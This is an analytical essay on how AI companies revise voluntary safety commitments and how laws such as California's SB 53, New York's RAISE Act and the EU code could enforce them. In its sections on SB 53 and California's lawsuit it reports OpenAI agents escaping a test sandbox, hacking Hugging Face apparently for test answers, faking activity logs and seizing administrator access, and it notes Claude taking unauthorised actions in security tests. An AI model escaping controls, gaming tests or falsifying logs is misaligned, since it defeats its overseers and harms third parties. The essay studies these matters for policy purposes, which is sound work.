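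Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. The strongest safeguards might be more than any single company could put in place. RAND considers its highest level of security, Level 5, "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could force it to pause.

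These reasons support different changes. If thresholds are hard to measure, a company should find better tests or act on weaker evidence, as Anthropic says it did with Level 3, not drop the promise to pause. If Level 5 security is impossible, Anthropic had grounds to stop promising it, but that doesn't explain why it also moved Level 4, a lower standard, to the recommendations. Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, and it could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise.

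### Was it a broken promise?

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticized Anthropic for replacing its pause commitment, which the blog called a brake, with paperwork. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blog accepted his logic but objected that the industry's most safety-focused company gave up its founding promise without anyone forcing it to.

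Williams and Freund were at first negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They saw three options for the company. It could have kept the promise and paused, but Anthropic believed this would have left it unable to do leading safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but this would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause was likely.

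They still objected that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that publishing a report that describes high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, and worried that other companies might now weaken their frameworks without adding any transparency in return. They argued that Anthropic could also have bound itself in less burdensome ways, such as promising minimum staffing for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release very capable models.

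Anthropic never technically broke its pause commitment, because it changed the policy before the condition for a pause arose. Colorado's legislature similarly removed the duty to prevent discrimination before any company had to obey it. But people may have relied on Anthropic's commitment in the meantime, including employees who joined because of it and legislators who thought the industry was already restraining itself. If so, they lost what they had relied on, even though the company had not broken its promise.

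### The threshold arrives

Anthropic soon reached a threshold much like one the old promise had covered. The threshold is for AI that speeds up AI research enough to make models improve at twice the normal rate. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up progress but something else slows it down, so the overall pace stays the same.

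Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

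Unless the exception for competitors applied, the old policy would have required Anthropic to have security against government hackers at that point or stop until it did. The current policy requires Anthropic to pursue its own safety goals and to let an outsider review the full text of any Risk Report it heavily redacts.

The November announcement partly supports Anthropic's case for the change. A company that had redefined the threshold to avoid reaching it would be unlikely to have announced four months later that it had done so. The announcement also fits the argument about incentives, since Anthropic was more willing to admit crossing the threshold once doing so had lighter consequences. But those lighter consequences also mean that the admission does less to protect anyone.

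Outside review also has limits. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and interviews, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

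### What other companies changed

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than those in many corporate policies, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The revision also removed political persuasion from the dangers that the framework tracks.

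OpenAI let an easily measured promise lapse. In July 2023 it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters the team had never received anything close to that share.

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It made its adoption of some measures depend partly on whether other developers adopted them, much as Anthropic later did. But it also expanded the framework to cover models that manipulate people's beliefs and models that might resist human control, and it extended safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

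Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but, despite its promises, published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament later accused it of breaking its commitments from the Seoul summit. Google replied that the first release was experimental. A promise to report "at release" therefore has to define what counts as a release.

In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It had made the pledge after thousands of employees protested against its work on a military drone project. Google replaced these bans with a general statement about human rights and international law. Two executives explained that global competition for AI leadership had intensified and that democracies should lead. The pledge had lasted more than six years, longer than any frontier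 safety framework has existed. By the time Google dropped it, defence work had become more attractive and competitors had already started to take on such work.

### Promises that held

Three days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it lost its place as a government supplier because it had kept its limits on how Claude could be used. It had won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

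President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

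Anthropic kept its limits on use under heavy political pressure in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause under competitive pressure. One difference is that a long pause could have let competitors overtake it, while losing the contract took away a small part of its revenue and none of its technical lead. The supply-chain label threatened much more, though, because it could frighten off other customers. The limits were also short and clear, so employees would have noticed if the company had abandoned them. Keeping them brought some rewards, as employees of rival companies signed letters of support and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

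Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept their promises about safeguards against biological weapons so far. Anthropic switched on its Level 3 protections in May 2025, before it was sure its model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same two months later, when it released an agent and could not rule out that it was dangerous. Both companies had the safeguards ready, and Anthropic says it could apply them at reasonable cost. Neither has yet had to delay a flagship model for months because the required safeguards didn't exist.

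Anthropic has kept some of its newer promises ahead of schedule. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one goal in October 2026, almost three months before the target date, by building an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters and comparing the results with those from outsiders paid to find such flaws. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and decided it had succeeded, so the result is encouraging but hard to check.

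### The six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

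Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing models to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It kept selling its existing models and continued other research.

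Anthropic had already slowed down once that year, after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave pretraining researchers similar tasks. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff to worrying model activity within 30 minutes and pauses that activity if they can't resolve the alert in time, according to Fortune (2026).

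The November delay will probably have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, or around 6% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The likely reason for the small effect is that researchers keep finding better methods while pretraining is paused, and the training run can use them when it starts in January.

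A less prominent promise from Anthropic might achieve more than the pretraining delay. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more and more research, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates are very uncertain, but the reasoning behind them is sensible, because the waiting period applies to every new model and the pretraining delay happens only once.

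Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a delay would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. The risk of exposure is a reasonable deterrent, but a weak one against a half-truth. If the old schedule was already slipping, Anthropic could describe a four-week delay as six weeks without anyone outside knowing.

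Amodei says that the outside evaluators Anthropic promised in September have started work at the company. They could compare the training schedule from before the decision with the actual one and publish whether the two differ by six weeks, which would reveal little that competitors could use. Anthropic's internal channel for reporting violations helps less, because it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which doesn't include the delay. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2.

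### Why delay after dropping the duty to pause?

The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, which is that Anthropic dropped the promise because it never meant to slow down. It also fits badly with the company's argument for the change, since Anthropic slowed down alone while its competitors were free to continue. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think a short delay would ruin the company.

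A plausible way to reconcile the two decisions is that Anthropic is willing to lose a few weeks but unwilling to promise an indefinite stop. Under the old policy, a pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, which could have taken years for security against government hackers. The company chooses how long a voluntary delay lasts, so the delay is less of a burden on the company but also provides less protection.

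The voluntary version also lacks a standard that anyone can apply. Anthropic says it wanted better security and alignment, but its announcement doesn't include a test that the next model must pass before training starts. The teams it reassigned earlier in the year did have exit criteria. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders won't know what satisfied Anthropic.

One delay is also weak evidence that Anthropic would delay again, especially as it became a listed company on November 19. The old promise was meant to hold even if the company's leaders or competitive position changed. Williams and Freund may be right that the promise would have failed, but the November decision isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have stopped for longer if it had still been bound.

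### Learning or erosion?

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and some of its revisions look like real learning. But a company that wants to weaken a promise can describe the change in the same words. As in banking, two tests help distinguish correction from weakening: whether anyone had tried the old rule, and whether the company replaced what it removed.

| Change | Had the company tried the old rule? | Did it publish what went wrong? | Did it provide comparable protection instead? |
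| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's longer gap between tests | Yes, for a year | Yes | Partly; it promised better tests |
| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders | No | It gave reasons but no results | No |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | No | Yes on thresholds, no on pausing | Partly; reports replaced a limit |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | No | No | Partly; it must announce any adjustment |
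| Google's dropped weapons pledge | Yes, for six years | No; it cited competition | A general statement of principle |

The longer gap between tests looks most like learning, and the weapons pledge looks most like erosion. Anthropic's promise to pause is somewhere in between, because the company learned something about measuring dangerous abilities but never had to pause, so it had no experience of pausing to learn from.

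Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. A company that edits its framework without disclosing the changes may look more consistent than it is. Anthropic publishes such a log, which is largely why critics can examine its record so closely.

Even a good log contains only the reasons that a company wants to give. Applying the old and new versions of a rule to the same model and publishing both results would give better evidence. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the revision has lowered the level of protection, whatever the company's motive. An outside evaluator could have done this when Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July. Records from before the change would also help show whether the company revised the rule because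 of something it had learned. It probably did if engineers had complained for months that a test gave useless results, but probably not if the complaints began when a product launch was at risk.

If competition was the real obstacle, as Anthropic argues, the company should accept a strict duty to stop once that duty applies to everyone. Its recent conduct is mixed evidence of whether it would. The bill it circulated in October would have made it hard for the government to block a model, but in his November essay Amodei said the government should be able to block both the release and the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. If Congress takes up such a bill, Anthropic's lobbying on the details will be better evidence of why it dropped the promise than anything it has written about version 3.0.

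## Making company commitments legally enforceable

A legislature can require each AI company to publish a safety framework and follow it, instead of writing a safety standard itself. California did this with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53's main duties fall on companies that train a model above the law's computing threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns their promises into duties like this:

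1. The company publishes a frontier safety framework. It must describe the company's approach to ten topics, such as identifying dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and managing the risks of models used only inside the company.
2. The company must follow that framework.
3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it is following the framework. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.
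4. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part.
5. If it makes a material change to the framework, it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.
6. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
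7. It may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

The second step matters most. A company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. The smallest company covered earns that much in about 18 hours. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general could try to count each model or each broken promise separately. Even so, releasing a leading model a month early might earn a company far more than it would pay in penalties.

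The whistleblower rules may do more to deter violations, because employees can see them when outsiders can't. If a dismissed employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These rules protect only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risks, so other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

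### What lawmakers gave up

SB 53 replaced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a way to shut their models down. Newsom argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", but SB 53 has much the same limit.

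Lawmakers also softened SB 53 to overcome industry objections, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they traded away safety and liability provisions. But some changes made the bill stricter. An early California State Assembly analysis describes a bill about risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Assembly's September 2025 analysis puts the number of deaths at 50. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

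The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of the text with wording based on California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

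New York's law still goes further than California's in two ways. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has had to comply with it yet.

Illinois added the outside audits that California had dropped. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

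California returned to auditing in 2026, when it passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Recognising auditors is easier than making companies hire them, but it creates an industry with a reason to ask for compulsory audits later.

### A company can promise less

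Because SB 53 holds a company to its own text, a careful lawyer will want that text to be short and vague. The lawyer might change "We will not release a model until outside experts have tested it" in a draft framework to "We consult outside experts where appropriate," which is almost impossible to break. A company that makes many precise promises therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that makes few.

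Anthropic keeps its legal duties and its voluntary promises in separate documents. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The explanation, a new Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

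Two months later, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. It had said in its post on the compliance framework that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly", but a company can still abandon a commitment publicly.

Companies have good reason to keep two documents. A company can set an ambitious goal in a voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit if it falls short. If every such goal became a legal duty, companies would probably publish fewer. But outsiders can easily assume that the law covers the more ambitious document when it may cover only the other one.

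The attorney general could argue that SB 53 covers both documents. The law defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit. Anthropic could reply that the duty to comply applies only to the document it published to satisfy the law. No court has settled this question.

SB 53's ban on false statements is broader than its requirement that a company follow its framework. The ban covers any materially misleading statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it. If Anthropic had lied about its six-week training delay, it might have violated the law even though no framework required the delay. But a company can openly change its mind without making a false statement.

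Another weakness of SB 53 is that companies can justify a change after making it. A company could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The public would find some clues in the report published with the model, but would have no chance to object before the release. Requiring 30 days' notice before such a change takes effect would fix this and still let companies set their own thresholds.

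### Procedure and modesty

SB 53 prescribes a procedure but lets each company decide the level of safety. According to the September Assembly analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no particular standard. This is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies have much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design safeguards and disclose the evidence. Governments can then verify companies' claims and later write better laws.

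That approach depends on governments learning about serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for the test's answers. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

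Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report such deception if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the evaluation was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so a stricter official could plausibly have decided that OpenAI had to report the attack.

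Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered it. He is not neutral, but even OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has called for strengthening SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The recent record suggests that modest duties last longer because they are modest. SB 53 is in force, while New York and Colorado removed their strictest duties before any company had to obey them. The largest developers already published most of what SB 53 requires, so they would gain little from repeal. But opposition has continued despite the law's modesty, and several federal proposals would have displaced it. Eleven months is also too short a time to call the law durable.

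A modest law might also make stricter laws easier to pass. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois added audits to a similar design. But legislators might treat a weak law as proof that they have dealt with the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, Newsom's office answered critics by pointing to SB 53.

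### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

- hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face
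- OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped
- its agents also broke into foreign government databases containing health information, and gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself
- OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint cites two old, general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws intact, so the state can sue over an incident that SB 53 did not require the company to report.

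Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost and to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

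The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, and $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. Those penalties were set at $1,250 per violation under this law and a related one.

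OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, but other labs' incidents are a poor answer to the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own statements were true. Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the claims.

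### What old laws can enforce

Deception law suits safety promises because a court can compare what an AI company said with what it did, without deciding how safe the company should be. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, so those policies could become evidence against it. But deception law, like SB 53, is hard to enforce against a company that promises nothing specific.

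Nuisance claims don't depend on a company's promises, but courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI concerns the company's own testing, which is closer to a traditional nuisance than a product sale is.

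If the state wins or settles, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt specific controls and punish it for ignoring them. The order would set a specific level of protection for OpenAI, which SB 53 doesn't do. It would not bind OpenAI's competitors, but it would show them what a court might require.

The state can also compel evidence. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could investigate the attack only because OpenAI allowed it. They agreed to study just 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Bonta served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He says OpenAI answered with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. A court can settle that dispute,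 but an invited evaluator has no legal power to make a company hand over evidence.

None of this requires federal permission. California's voters elect the attorney general, so the president can't dismiss him. Other states have acted too, including some with Republican attorneys general. In June, Florida sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT and also alleged deception and nuisance (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

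These general laws are probably more durable than any AI law. They have applied to businesses of every kind for decades, and the main preemption bills of 2026 would have left them in place. Their main drawback is that they usually work only after something has gone wrong. An attorney general with many other cases may also settle for less than the public needs, or lose interest after an election.

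### Other routes

| Route | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | The state legislature, or Congress through preemption; each company can rewrite its own framework |
| State consumer-protection and nuisance law | State attorneys general and some local prosecutors | The state legislature; courts, by interpreting it |
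| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | The Parliament and member states for the Act; the Commission for the code |
| Federal ban on deceptive practices | The FTC | Congress; the FTC decides which cases to bring |
| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission and shareholders | Congress, the commission and the courts |
| Contracts | The parties | The parties, by agreement |
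| Public benefit corporation status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by vote |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its trustees, through the directors they elect | A large enough majority of shareholders |
| Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI and the attorneys general, by agreement |

### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

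Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, sends it to the AI Office and gives the office a report on each model's risks. It must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days. A company might therefore have to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack to the EU but not to California, though this could depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested.

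Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

Europe comes closer than California to requiring an actual level of safety, because developers must reduce risks as well as describe their approach to them. But each signatory defines which risks it considers acceptable, subject to the AI Office's judgement. Signatories send the office their full frameworks but publish at most summaries. The office's independence is limited because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and has already supported delaying other parts of the Act.

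### Federal deception law and contracts

The FTC can treat a broken safety promise as a deceptive practice. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. The process took seven years and depended on two administrations being willing to pursue it. The president can now dismiss FTC commissioners at will, so an administration opposed to enforcement could stop such cases without changing the law.

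If a listed company makes a false statement about safety and its shares fall when the truth emerges, shareholders can sue for their losses without the government's permission. Anthropic became exposed to such suits when it listed in November 2026. But courts often dismiss vague statements as mere optimism, and a 1995 law protects many predictions that come with proper warnings. Investors can also claim only for their own losses, so they would have nothing to claim if breaking a promise made the company more profitable.

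A contract can be much stricter. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agreed to follow a specific version of its safety framework, and could sue if the developer broke that agreement. But the customer could also waive the term in exchange for a lower price, and the public would have no say.

Government contracts let some people outside the government help enforce company commitments. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows that a contractor lied to get federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle one employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. An agency could apply the law to AI by making safety tests a condition of payment, but a later administration could remove that condition from new contracts.

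Federal contracts can also weaken safety rules. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract, so a federal agency might be able to free a supplier from part of the law without an act of Congress. The contract would have to actually conflict with a duty under the law, for example through a secrecy clause that forbids the company to report an incident.

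### Company structure

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects directors who sacrifice some profit for safety, but does little to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people harmed by an unsafe model cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less.

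Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They can replace directors who neglect safety, a stronger power than publishing a critical report. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. This resembles formal entrenchment, but the shareholders who can override it have the most to gain from higher profits. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so it protects the company's mission as the trustees understand it rather than any particular promise.

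State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's safeguards because it began as a charity. An attorney general can protect a charity's assets and purpose, as a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation explains. In a 2025 letter quoted by MLex, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to ensure that AI is deployed safely, and that their offices would enforce that duty.

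Both approved OpenAI's restructuring that October, subject to conditions. The nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release. The directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. These terms are unusually strong because a public official can enforce them and OpenAI can't withdraw from them on its own.

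The conditions on OpenAI didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack less than a year later. Halting releases is of little use against an accident during internal testing, and a committee can act only on what the company's staff notice and report. Outsiders who think OpenAI has broken the conditions can't enforce them in court. They can write to the attorneys general and hope that one of them acts, as a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI did in May 2026 over executives' alleged conflicts of interest (ArcaMax).
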